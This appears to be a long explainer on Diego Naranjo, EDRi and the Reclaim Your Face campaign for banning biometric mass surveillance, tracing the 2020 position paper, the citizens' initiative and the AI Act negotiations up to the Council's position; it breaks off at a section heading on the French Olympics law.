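# Diego Naranjo and the campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

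## Diego Naranjo, EDRi and the 2020 case for a ban

Diego Naranjo is a Spanish human rights lawyer who was Head of Policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi) while it campaigned for an EU ban on biometric mass surveillance. EDRi is a Brussels-based network of civil society organisations (44 in 2020) that defends rights in digital policy. "Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaign's term for using face recognition and similar techniques to watch people in public places without first having a reason to suspect them. The campaign opened with a position paper in May 2020 and continued as a citizens' initiative. It then turned into a long dispute over the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

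Before he came to digital rights, Naranjo practised as a lawyer in Spain, worked on migration, labour and international criminal law, and helped found Grupo 17 de Marzo, a human rights organisation in Andalusia. He also spent time at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions, and the Free Software Foundation Europe. He joined EDRi in October 2014 and covered data protection, privacy and copyright. EDRi announced that he would step up from Senior Policy Advisor to Head of Policy in September 2019, though some profiles wrongly date that role from 2014.

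Naranjo's job was mostly coordination. EDRi's *Our Team* page from September 2021 says that he oversees the policy team and covers encryption and the privacy of communications himself. Ella Jakubowska leads the advocacy on biometric surveillance, and Sarah Chander leads the work on AI. Most of EDRi's public statements on the AI Act therefore came from Jakubowska and Chander, and are not evidence of Naranjo's own views.

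### Face matching and the law in 2020

FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019) describes how face recognition software finds a face in an image, measures its features and compares them with those of other faces. The stored measurements form a template, a numerical representation of the face. Faces are hard to protect because people cannot change them or easily hide them. A camera in the street can also capture a face, unlike a fingerprint or DNA, and people usually cannot prevent it.

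The number of templates the software compares matters most for the later dispute. A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it makes a one-to-one comparison, called verification, to check that the person is the one who enrolled. A police camera that checks faces against a watchlist makes a one-to-many comparison, called identification, to find out whether a person is anywhere on the list. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, points out that a camera above a crowd compares many with many, because the software has to scan everyone in view even when the police want one person. False alarms increase with the number of people scanned. If a system wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand, a station with 50,000 passengers a day would have 50 false alarms daily.

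EU law already restricted the use of biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's body or behaviour and that allow or confirm unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify people, with exceptions such as when the person gives explicit consent, or when a proportionate law with safeguards permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. When police process data to fight crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. It lets them use biometric data only where "strictly necessary" and where a law authorises it, and consent is not a legal basis.

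Changing such rules normally requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then each settle a position and negotiate until they agree on one text. In early 2020 the Commission had not yet proposed a law. It had published a White Paper on AI in February, setting out options, and was asking the public for comments. Weiss (2020), writing for a trade site on identity technology, noted that the EU had reportedly considered a temporary ban on facial recognition and then dropped it from the final draft. The White Paper instead treated the technology as "high risk", which would mean mandatory checks before use. EDRi wrote its paper for that consultation.

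### The argument of the May 2020 paper

EDRi published the paper on 13 May 2020, with Jakubowska as lead author and Naranjo as co-lead. Twenty-eight organisations took part in the consultation on it, so the paper sets out the network's position, and its individual arguments can't safely be attributed to Naranjo alone.

In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) follow the Council of Europe in defining mass surveillance as any monitoring that is not "targeted" at a specific individual. They add, citing FRA, that untargeted surveillance starts without prior suspicion. They use "public space" to include streets, parks and hospitals, privately owned places such as shopping centres and stadiums, and the internet. They care little about the technology, writing that a team of people reviewing footage could do the same harm as an algorithm, though AI allows it on a far larger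 scale.

Face recognition falls under that definition because of how it treats passers-by. The software has to measure every commuter's face and compare it with the watchlist to establish that the commuter is not on it, even if the list has only forty suspects and police might call the search targeted. Deleting the result a second later does not undo the processing. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), a short explainer from that December, gives the example of Brussels airport, where Belgian police had run cameras that checked all visitors against a watchlist. In his statement for the launch, published in EUbusiness' *Civil society calls for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2020), Naranjo said that accepting the practice means being recorded "as if we were in a perpetual police lineup". The campaign used the same image in the paper and in EDRi's *Ban Biometric Mass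 Surveillance* (2020), a leaflet asking readers to answer the Commission's consultation.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on a right only if a law provides for them, they leave the "essence" of the right intact, and they are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A measure is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim, and proportionate if the gain justifies the intrusion. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that scanning everybody is never the least intrusive option, so it fails the necessity test whatever its purpose. They also claim, more ambitiously, that constant and indiscriminate biometric surveillance destroys the essence of privacy, dignity and free assembly. If that is right, the practice is unlawful even when it catches criminals, and judges do not need to weigh its benefits against the intrusion.

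The paper bases its argument about harm to freedom of assembly on the German Constitutional Court's Census judgment of 1983. The judges reasoned that people who wonder whether unusual behaviour is being recorded will try not to attract attention, and that people who expect the state to register their presence at a meeting may stay away. They held that this harms the common good as well as the individual, because democracy depends on citizens taking part. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and FRA had raised the same worry about face recognition at demonstrations. The account is plausible, but the paper supports it only with judicial reasoning and reports from human rights bodies, and cites no measurement of how many people stay at home.

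"Function creep" is the use of a system for purposes beyond those that originally justified it. Jakubowska and Naranjo mention the bulk collection of communications metadata, which states introduced to find terrorists and later extended to crimes such as burglary. CCTV is open to the same expansion, because an operator can add face recognition to an existing network. They also cite a case from the pandemic, which began while they were working on the paper. Poland required people in quarantine to use an app with face recognition and sent police to anyone who failed to supply a selfie within 20 minutes.

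The paper also addresses accuracy, by 2020 the best-known objection to face recognition. The software made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and for a member of an over-policed group, a false match can mean being stopped repeatedly. The study cited here, Joy Buolamwini's *Gender Shades*, tested programs that guess a person's gender, which is related to identification but is a different task. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that fixing the software would not remove the danger, because "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse". A flawless system would track and profile its targets without losing them, and would end anonymity in public for everyone else.

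That is true of a state that puts protesters or migrants on its watchlist, but much less clearly true of a list containing only people wanted for murder, where every improvement in accuracy spares innocent passers-by a wrongful stop. The claim does show that accuracy alone cannot settle the matter, since the harm depends on who draws up the list and what happens to everyone else's data.

### The Marseille schools

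The paper's most detailed case concerns two lycées in the south of France, Ampère in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. In December 2018 the regional council voted to test face recognition gates at their entrances, under an agreement with Cisco. According to Mélenchon's parliamentary question to the interior minister, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA* (2019), about a hundred volunteers out of roughly a thousand pupils were to take part. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, objected in October 2019. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quoted the CNIL's finding that the system was neither necessary nor proportionate for pupils who were mostly minors.

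Applying their test, Jakubowska and Naranjo accept that controlling who enters a school is a legitimate aim. They argue that the system is unnecessary, because identity badges would do, and disproportionate, because the region would be collecting sensitive data on children just to control entry. They also consider pupils' consent invalid, since pupils are in no position to refuse the authority that runs their school. As an example of what can happen to those who refuse, they describe a Polish school that used a biometric system for lunches and made pupils who opted out wait until 600 others had been served.

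The Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020) had annulled the council's decision on 27 February, and its judges agreed with most of this. They found that a signature on a form did not show free consent from people under the school's authority, and that the region had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if need be, would be insufficient. Separately from the biometric issues, they found that the supervision of pupils was a matter for head teachers and that the region had no power to launch the trial.

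The paper is probably wrong to treat the trial as having taken place. Jakubowska and Naranjo write that it gathered data unlawfully and that the region "seemed to deploy" it before receiving the CNIL's opinion. *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, also states that the systems were in place from February 2019. But the region told the court that it had never carried out the experiment because it lacked the CNIL's approval, and the judges proceeded on that basis. AFP also reported that the schools were still waiting for approval in October 2019.

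The case is also an odd example for a paper about crowds, because a gate that checks a hundred enrolled volunteers has little in common with a camera over a public square. Jakubowska and Naranjo leave out a more relevant part of the plan, the "trajectory tracking" described by the Tribunal administratif de Marseille, which would have followed occasional visitors as well as pupils. The outcome supports EDRi's claim that such uses were already illegal, but it also helps opponents of a new ban, because it shows that existing law could stop such a use before it began.

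### What EDRi counted and what it demanded

According to the paper, at least 15 European countries had experimented with biometric technologies in public spaces in ways that lead to mass surveillance. A footnote names them: the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Serbia, Switzerland and, by then, the UK were outside the EU, which leaves twelve member states. The footnote does not list each country's deployments, so it is unclear whether they were police systems, school trials or football club cameras.

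A few months earlier, FRA had found few examples of national police forces using live face recognition, though several were testing it. Hungary planned 35,000 cameras with the capability, and Sweden's data protection authority had just allowed police to compare CCTV images with a watchlist of more than 40,000 pictures. FRA's and EDRi's accounts can both be right, because EDRi was counting experiments of every kind. Its count is weak evidence of how often people in Europe were actually scanned.

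Jakubowska and Naranjo make six demands. They ask the member states to halt all biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, disclose every existing and planned deployment, and abandon legislation that would authorise more such processing. They ask the Commission to stop funding such projects, review the EU's own laws on biometrics and repeal or recast them where necessary, and bring about an "immediate and indefinite ban", taking governments to court if need be. The ban would apply to companies and local councils as well as the police.

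The ban would not cover unlocking one's own phone, consensual authentication or the surveillance of a specific suspect, provided the system has no potential for mass use. Police would still have to meet four conditions. The measure must be strictly necessary and proportionate. A public and precise law must provide for it. There must be safeguards against abuse, including individual suspicion of a serious crime, independent authorisation and notice to the people whose data the police captured. The authorities must also keep the data secure.

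### How well the argument holds

The ban is meant to apply wherever processing has "the effect or potential effect" of establishing mass surveillance. Including potential effects makes sense if function creep is real, because a rule limited to actual effects would apply only after the cameras were up. But almost any system that can identify one face can identify thousands, so the wording could also ban the targeted uses that the paper says it would leave alone. Elsewhere Jakubowska and Naranjo also include systems that might contribute to a "perception" of mass surveillance. They bring in iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to detect lies at the border from travellers' faces, while conceding that it did not scan passers-by indiscriminately. Someone who strongly objects to lie detectors at borders could still think that the term had become too vague for an inspector to apply. That December,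 EDRi narrowed the definition to processing that is indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted, on a large scale, and without the control or knowledge of the people passing by.

The claim that the practice is already illegal also has a weak point. It depends on the "essence" argument, which has less support in case law than the paper implies. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of privacy. But in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down the blanket retention of metadata as disproportionate while finding the essence of privacy intact, because the law did not give authorities access to content. Jakubowska and Naranjo acknowledge this in a footnote. A log of which faces passed which camera seems at least as similar to metadata as to the content of communications. EDRi could still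 win on proportionality, as the challengers did in 2014, but it would then have to argue about particular systems and their benefits. By 2023, EDRi itself was writing that the Law Enforcement Directive contained no clear prohibition.

The evidence on CCTV is not a good guide to whether face recognition works. Jakubowska and Naranjo observe that even supporters of CCTV have struggled to prove that it prevents crime, and that it helps investigations only in limited circumstances. They cite one article for this, a study of what intelligence officials say about surveillance technology. A thief filmed by an ordinary camera may reasonably expect never to be identified, and face recognition changes that. Investigators most want face recognition for identifying people after the event, and investigation is the one use for which Jakubowska and Naranjo grant that cameras have some value. The record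 of CCTV therefore cannot show that face recognition fails, though this does not show that it works. The high error rates in British police trials, which they also cite, are more relevant.

Many regulators who shared EDRi's worries preferred safeguards to a ban. Riehle's *FRA Looks into Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) reports that FRA wanted a detailed legal framework to determine when processing facial images is necessary and proportionate. The CNIL, whose objection to the school gates EDRi quotes with approval, did not want a general ban either. It issued conditions for experiments, and Inside Privacy's *French Supervisory Authority Publishes Guidance on Facial Recognition* lists them, beginning with an established need for highly reliable authentication that less intrusive means could not meet. Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position* reports that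 the CNIL accepted a voluntary trial at the Nice Carnival.

The paper replies that the Commission should no more "risk-assess" biometric mass surveillance than it would genocide or torture. This comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because the ban on torture is absolute and the right to privacy is not, unless the essence argument succeeds. The paper also offers a better, practical reply. Authorities had run many deployments with no sign of the impact assessments the law already required, and the data protection authorities lacked the money and political backing to stop them. Someone who has watched safeguards go unenforced has reason to want a rule that is harder to argue around. The paper offers no direct argument about a moratorium, but its view of accuracy implies one. A pause makes sense if better software would solve the problem, and EDRi thinks better software could make it worse.

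The paper misreports a survey result. Jakubowska and Naranjo write that over 80% of Europeans "are against sharing their facial image with authorities", and EDRi's *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020), the post that launched the paper, repeats the claim. The claim is based on early results of a FRA survey of more than 35,000 people. According to *EU Citizens Reluctant to Share their Biometric Data with Public Authorities*, a report from the conference where FRA presented those results, 17% were willing to share a facial image with public administration. The other 83% had not said they were against it. The question, printed in FRA's *Your rights matter* (2020), asked which kinds of personal information respondents would be willing to provide "to use a service", and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 58% ticked citizenship, so EDRi's reading would also imply that 42% of Europeans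 are against telling public authorities their citizenship.

The survey does show reluctance to share facial images. Far more people would give their home address (63%) than a picture of their face, and only 6% would give that picture to a private company. Willingness to share a facial image with public administration ranged from 9% in Germany, Poland and Romania to 65% in Cyprus. But the question didn't mention street cameras or the police. Joanna Goodey, who presented the early results for FRA, said that people tend to accept face recognition when asked about fighting terrorism and to object when asked about their own biometric data.

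## The citizens' initiative and the Commission's proposal, 2020 to 2021

EDRi and its allies formed a coalition called Reclaim Your Face, which launched in November 2020 and made a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) its central project. An ECI is the EU's official form of petition, and it is harder for the Commission to ignore than EDRi's 2020 paper was. If an ECI attracts a million valid signatures, with a minimum number in at least seven member states, the Commission must meet the organisers and reply formally, although it can still refuse to propose the law they want.

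### Registering the initiative

The organisers filed their request on 15 October 2020. On 11 November the Commission told them that it could not register the whole text, because a European citizens' initiative may only ask it to propose a legal act. According to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the organisers had also asked for a Commission recommendation, comprehensive research and infringement procedures, which are legal actions against member states that break EU law. EDRi's paper had also called for the Commission to take governments to court, so the campaign had to drop part of its programme and ask only for a new law.

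The organisers submitted an amended text on 7 December 2020, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021. The Commission addressed its decision to the organisers through their two contact persons, Riccardo Coluccini and "Mr Diego Javier NARANJO BARROSO". This is the strongest evidence of Naranjo's personal role in the campaign. It shows that he represented the initiative to the Commission, but not that he wrote the text. Jakubowska commented publicly for EDRi when signing opened.

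The registered text calls for a law against "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics which can lead to unlawful mass surveillance", whether by public or private bodies, including in trials. On its own, this wording is slightly circular because it doesn't specify which surveillance is unlawful. The annex, reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, is clearer and calls for the EU to prohibit biometric identification and profiling in publicly accessible spaces, including online.

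The Commission said such a law could be based on Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the protection of personal data, Article 114, which covers the harmonisation of national rules for the single market, or both, depending on whether the law banned biometrics or strictly regulated them. The annex also listed four accompanying measures, which the Commission left out of the registration. It said it could still take up three of them, but did not say this of the fourth, an end to EU funding for research into this kind of surveillance.

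The annex repeats EDRi's misreading of the FRA survey, this time as a claim that "83% of Europeans" oppose sharing face data with authorities. Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that supported the initiative, cited a better figure from a March 2021 YouGov poll in ten EU countries. Excluding undecided respondents, 55% opposed biometric surveillance in public spaces.

### Signatures and allies

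The coalition had 23 member organisations two months after the launch, according to EDRi's *ECI* (2021), and 39 when it began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021). By late April it had 60.

Signatures were much harder to get. The Commission extended the collection period to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic, but the initiative ended with 78,092 signatures, less than 8% of the million required, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* More than 43,500 people had signed by 1 April 2021, so over half of the support came in the first six weeks. The remaining sixteen months added fewer than 35,000 names. The campaign seems to have reached people who already agreed with it and then found few others to sign.

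Signing took some effort because people had to give either a national identity number or their full address and date of birth, depending on their country. Every ECI faces that obstacle, though, and the small budget may have mattered more. The organisers declared about €47,000 in funding up to August 2021, nearly all of it from EDRi, for a petition that ran in thirteen languages. Because the initiative missed the threshold, the Commission never had to reply formally.

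While the signature count was still rising, the coalition tried to influence the AI law that the Commission was drafting. In *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), a letter of 1 April to Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, 52 organisations including EDRi asked for an explicit ban, legal limits on every other use of AI that violates fundamental rights, and a say for marginalised communities in drafting the law. They answered the objection that the GDPR already prohibits most biometric processing by citing Italy, where campaigners had successfully challenged a face recognition system in Como, but the same use then appeared in Turin. The signatories wanted a rule that would prevent new deployments, because a court or regulator can stop only one at a time.

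### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act three weeks later. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Article 5 banned a few practices, while developers could sell "high-risk" systems that passed certain checks. The proposal regulated "remote biometric identification" (RBI) and did not use the campaign's term, "biometric mass surveillance". RBI means identifying a person at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database, when the system's user does not know beforehand whether that person will be present.

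*Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation of the draft's biometric provisions, shows how many conditions the ban had. It covered RBI only when the police, or a body exercising police powers, used it in real time in a physical place open to the public. "Real time" included short delays, so that police could not escape the rule by waiting a few minutes. Even then, police could use RBI where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

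- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or prosecuting a suspect in any of the 32 categories of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance, after finding it necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases, police could begin before requesting authorisation. A member state also had to pass detailed national rules before its police could use any of the exceptions.

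All other RBI counted as high-risk. An outside body would normally have to check the system before sale, and two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slides for national delegations, gave examples of what the ban would and would not cover. It would cover police checking every face in a town square against a database in real time, but not police searching footage after the G20 summit in Hamburg, or the Danish football club Brøndby scanning faces outside its stadium to keep out banned fans.

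### Did the campaign put the ban there?

Reclaim Your Face says that its citizens' initiative put the topic on the political agenda. EDRi's *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses* supports this claim by comparing the 2020 White Paper, which proposed only checks for risky systems, with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained prohibitions. According to EDRi, several unnamed Commission staff said that Article 5 would not have existed without civil society campaigning, including the attention the initiative attracted. EDRi adds that the initiative's registration made the Commission publicly acknowledge that it had the power to act.

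It is plausible that pressure from NGOs turned a high-risk category into a partial ban, but there is little evidence that the citizens' initiative itself made the difference. The Commission had certainly changed its position, since in 2020 its vice-president Margrethe Vestager had said that existing data protection law already dealt with the problem. But the EU had reportedly considered a temporary ban before the White Paper came out, when the campaign did not yet exist. The campaign had been collecting signatures for only nine weeks when the proposal appeared. To register the initiative, the Commission only had to find that it was not "manifestly" outside the Commission's powers. In the same months, 116 members of the European Parliament wrote in favour of limits on AI, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called for a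 moratorium.

### EDRi's objections

EDRi and the coalition welcomed the proposal in principle but criticised its details. In EDRi's *EU’s AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), published the day of the proposal, Chander said that the proposal failed to prohibit "all forms of biometric mass surveillance". EDRi's August submission, *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), gives the fullest version of the critique.

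EDRi considered the line between live and retrospective identification arbitrary. Police could still run face recognition over stored footage, and combine footage from many places and weeks, without the limits on time and place or the authorisation rule that would apply to live use. The Commission treated live use as worse because it has an immediate impact and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result. An officer responding to an alert in a station has seconds to check a match that a detective could check over days. That is a good reason to worry more about wrongful stops, but it doesn't address a protester's fear that police will correctly identify her a month later.

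EDRi's objection is stronger against some retrospective searches than others. Running software over hours of film from a demonstration scans everyone who was there, just as a live camera would, but comparing one image of a burglar with a police database need not scan any bystanders. French police had used such a system to identify a suspect after a burglary in Lyon. In 2019 a court rejected his challenge, accepting that the software was one of several tools in the investigation. EDRi's argument about indiscriminate scanning does not justify banning RBI in public spaces without exception, as it wanted.

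On the exceptions, EDRi pointed out that the arrest warrant list includes forging administrative documents and trafficking in endangered plants, which are far from the terrorism and kidnapping that politicians usually mention. The Commission had partly conceded this, writing in the preamble that RBI would be necessary and proportionate to "highly varying degrees" across the list. EDRi also read "potential victims of crime" as allowing searches when a crime was only possible, a strained reading because the text requires a targeted search for specific people. Citing the legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021), EDRi objected that a judge could authorise a search on "clear indications" supplied by the police themselves, and had to consider the harm that might follow from refusing.

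The draft regulated emotion recognition and biometric categorisation even more lightly. Categorisation uses biometric data to sort people by traits such as sex, age, ethnic origin, or sexual or political orientation. The Commission saw manipulation as the main risk, so it generally required only that people be told such a system was operating. Police using categorisation to detect crime were exempt even from that. EDRi wanted both practices banned. Its criticism of the notice requirement is persuasive, since a notice on a street camera is little use to someone who has to walk down the street.

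### Companies, employers and Naranjo's article

EDRi's other main objection was that the ban left out companies, and public authorities acting for purposes other than law enforcement. The Commission replied that the GDPR already restricted such uses. The Marseille ruling supports the Commission, because the judges used existing law to stop the schools' facial recognition gates. But the Danish data protection authority approved Brøndby's stadium system, subject to safeguards, which supports EDRi. Whether the GDPR is enough depends on whether one thinks the Danish authority was wrong.

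Naranjo addressed these private uses in his response to the proposal, *Workplace, public space* (2021), which Social Europe published on 2 June. He wrote it with Oliver Roethig, head of the service workers' federation UNI Europa, a partner in the Reclaim Your Face campaign. Their trade union case for the ban is that workers who expect cameras to recognise them will be less willing to organise or protest. A company could use its CCTV to pick out "troublemakers" at a demonstration outside its headquarters, and police could identify the leaders of a march. They conclude that the law must go beyond the Commission's proposal and ban biometric mass surveillance "by both private and public actors".

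These are mostly hypothetical. Roethig and Naranjo's concrete example of a company watching its workers is Amazon spying on private Facebook groups, which did not involve facial recognition. But they did identify a real gap, because Article 5 would not have applied to an employer filming a picket line, who is not a law enforcement authority. A wider ban in public spaces would have closed only part of the gap, since the draft did not count most offices, warehouses and factories as publicly accessible. Roethig and Naranjo therefore wanted the use of AI inside the workplace to be subject to collective bargaining. They objected that the draft let the companies selling such systems assess themselves, "leaving the fox to guard the henhouse". That was accurate for workplace AI in general, though the Commission had proposed stricter checks for RBI.

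IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial workers' unions, also supported an outright ban. It called the Commission's plan insufficient, especially because of the risk from non-state actors.

### The case for regulated police use

*Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (2021) reports on a workshop that a research chair in Grenoble held with Microsoft five days after the Commission published its proposal. Commission officials, police, regulators and campaigners attended. Participants said that police in several member states considered remote biometric identification useful if the law set proper limits, and that France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had already defended it in the White Paper consultation. They also stressed that policing and public order are mainly national matters. The Commission had therefore made a ban the default and left each country to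 decide whether to relax it.

The argument about national powers is weaker than it looks, because EU law already restricted how police process biometric data, and the Commission had just registered an initiative for a full ban on the basis that the treaties might allow one. National governments' wish to keep the technology probably explains more. The promised national debate was also uncertain. The draft did not define "national law", and under the Law Enforcement Directive a legal basis need not be an act of parliament, so in some countries a minister's decree might have been enough.

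The practical case for allowing some police use is stronger. Gross's slides describe a kidnapped child, and a murder suspect known to be on the train from Madrid to Barcelona. To find the suspect, police would switch on remote biometric identification at the station for a limited time. Few people would want the police to leave it off. Two years later, Gikay still argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*.

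EDRi's best reply is that police can only search a station within the hour if the cameras, software and database are already in place. The draft banned the use of live RBI but not its sale or installation, so a city could build the whole network for rare emergencies and then have a reason to find more uses for an expensive, idle system. Requiring a judge's authorisation would limit that pressure only as long as judges refused weak requests.

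### The data protection authorities' joint opinion

On 18 June 2021 the campaign gained more powerful support from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS. Their formal advice on the proposal, *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), calls for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". The ban would cover faces, gait, voices, fingerprints and keystrokes, and would apply to companies as well as the police.

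The regulators shared several of EDRi's objections. They thought it unclear what counted as a "significant delay", and pointed out that a system could identify thousands of people within a few hours. Identifying protesters afterwards could deter people from demonstrating, just as live identification could. They also raised a point EDRi had not emphasised, that any large population will almost always include enough suspects at large to justify running the system. Although a judge would consider only one suspect per request, exceptions written for particular cases could therefore add up to continuous scanning of passengers for every suspect.

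They also wanted to ban using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, and to ban emotion recognition except for purposes such as health and research.

Pingen (2021), in *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, reports that in April the EDPS had already stressed the importance of a ban on RBI in public and regretted that the Commission had not taken up earlier calls for a moratorium. The CNIL, which had preferred conditions to a general ban, sits on the EDPB, but the board can decide by majority, so its opinion doesn't prove that every member had changed its mind. The opinion was advisory, and Parliament and the Council could disregard it. EDRi adopted the regulators' wording almost at once. Its August submission asks for a general ban on the "automated recognition of human features" in public spaces, which goes further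 than its 2020 paper, where it had still left room for the surveillance of a specific suspect.

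## The negotiations and the dispute with governments, 2021 to 2023

The coalition had the regulators' support but still had to persuade Parliament and the Council, the two institutions that would write the final law. It won over a majority in Parliament. The governments in the Council, however, wanted to give the police more leeway than the Commission had proposed.

### What the coalition wanted banned

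On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on behalf of Reclaim Your Face. The free-expression group Article 19 (2022) published the letter. The signatories included EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Privacy International, Statewatch, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials and Football Supporters Europe. About a dozen were from outside Europe.

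They asked for the Commission's ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) to bind companies and all public bodies as well as the police, to cover retrospective as well as live identification, and to have no exceptions. They repeated the campaign's case about anonymity and protest, and argued that the exceptions would in practice give a legal basis to uses that data protection law should already prohibit. That overstated the legal effect, since police could use an exception only if their own country passed a law allowing it. But a government that wanted such a law could now copy the Commission's terms and tell critics that the EU had approved them.

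The letter also improved on the 2020 paper, whose ban on anything with the "potential" for mass surveillance was hard to apply. The signatories defined a use as remote if the cameras are far enough away to scan several people, who might be identified without knowing it. A warning notice would not change that. Passport gates would remain legal. An inspector could apply most of this by checking where the camera is.

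The evidence of harm was less convincing, because the worst cases came from outside the EU: the persecution of Uyghurs in China, the suppression of protest in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, and wrongful arrests, mostly in the United States. Within the EU, the signatories mentioned the scanning of football fans, schoolchildren and commuters, which shows that the technology was spreading but not that it had led to comparable abuse.

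The letter was milder on other biometric practices. It asked MEPs to stop "discriminatory or manipulative" categorisation and to address the risks of emotion recognition. The demands had grown by September 2023. Biometric Update's *Civil society groups want broader restrictions on biometrics use in AI Act* describes a letter in which more than 100 groups, including EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and Statewatch, called for bans on both practices, as well as on predictive policing and risk assessments of migrants. They also wanted the RBI ban to apply in border areas and a ban on exporting any system prohibited in the EU.

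The reasons differed by practice. Categorisation by ethnicity or sexuality invites discrimination even if the software never identifies anyone by name. EDRi objected to emotion recognition partly on the grounds that it rests on pseudo-science. Its argument about face recognition was nearly the reverse, that the technology would become more dangerous as it improved, but the two arguments are compatible. Predictive policing software estimates who will commit crimes, or where, usually from past records. If police have watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the software can direct them back there. Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*, a statement from July 2023, makes the broader complaint that such surveillance falls mostly on people already marginalised and weakens their procedural rights.

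The coalition argued that migrants needed separate protection because border authorities were using AI to track and profile them. In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Chander and Jakubowska asked for a ban on AI that helps authorities carry out illegal pushbacks, in which they force people back across a border. The argument for an export ban was that if a system is too dangerous for Europeans, it is hard to defend selling it to a government with fewer restraints. According to The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023), Amnesty said that China had used products made in the EU to watch Uyghurs.

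### Who spoke for EDRi

Naranjo was still Head of Policy, but he seems to have said little in public about these negotiations. Chander and Jakubowska supplied EDRi's quotes on the votes and the final deal. There is no known interview, hearing or article from 2022 or 2023, in Spanish or English, in which Naranjo argues about the Act's prohibitions in his own name. EDRi quoted him on its homepage in May 2022, but about the Pegasus spyware scandal.

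EDRi's review of the year, *Looking back at 2022* (2023), appeared with Naranjo's name and title. It uses "we" for the network throughout and credits the movement's influence for MEPs' support for a ban. Its figures for the campaign's support are higher than other counts. It gives the citizens' initiative more than 80,000 signatures, slightly above the campaign's own count, and describes a coalition of nearly 100 organisations representing over half a million supporters. At an event in Parliament two months earlier, the count had been 76 organisations, and in June 2023 EDRi put the number of supporters at a quarter of a million.

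### The Council widens the exceptions

Ministers adopted the Council's common position on 6 December 2022. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) kept the ban on live RBI by police but widened two of its three exceptions. The Commission had required a threat to life or safety to be imminent. The Council dropped that word and added threats to health and critical infrastructure, so a standing threat to an airport or power station might have been enough. Police could also look for suspects in crimes outside the European Arrest Warrant list if national law set a maximum sentence of at least five years. The press release, Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022), describes these changes as clarifying when police strictly need the technology, although they also expanded when police could use it.

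Heise's *AI Regulation* reports two further changes. Police and border guards could use RBI on someone who refused or was unable to identify themselves during a check. Prisons and border control areas would no longer count as public spaces. The first change concerns one person standing in front of an officer, which is some way from mass surveillance. The second matters more because everyone who crosses a controlled border has to pass through a border control area.

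The Council also excluded national security from the Act. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. It reports that on 18 November 2022 France's representative said the exclusion for security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Sweden and several others later supported France. The exclusion could matter more than any exception for crime, because an agency that could invoke national security would escape the Act's conditions as well as its ban.

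Germany was the main dissenter because its governing parties had promised to support an EU-wide ban. At the coalition's event with MEPs in November 2022, the German liberal Svenja Hahn said that only Germany opposed the technology in the Council, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Germany's objections did not stop the text, which the ambassadors had unanimously agreed to send to ministers.

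### The French Olympics law

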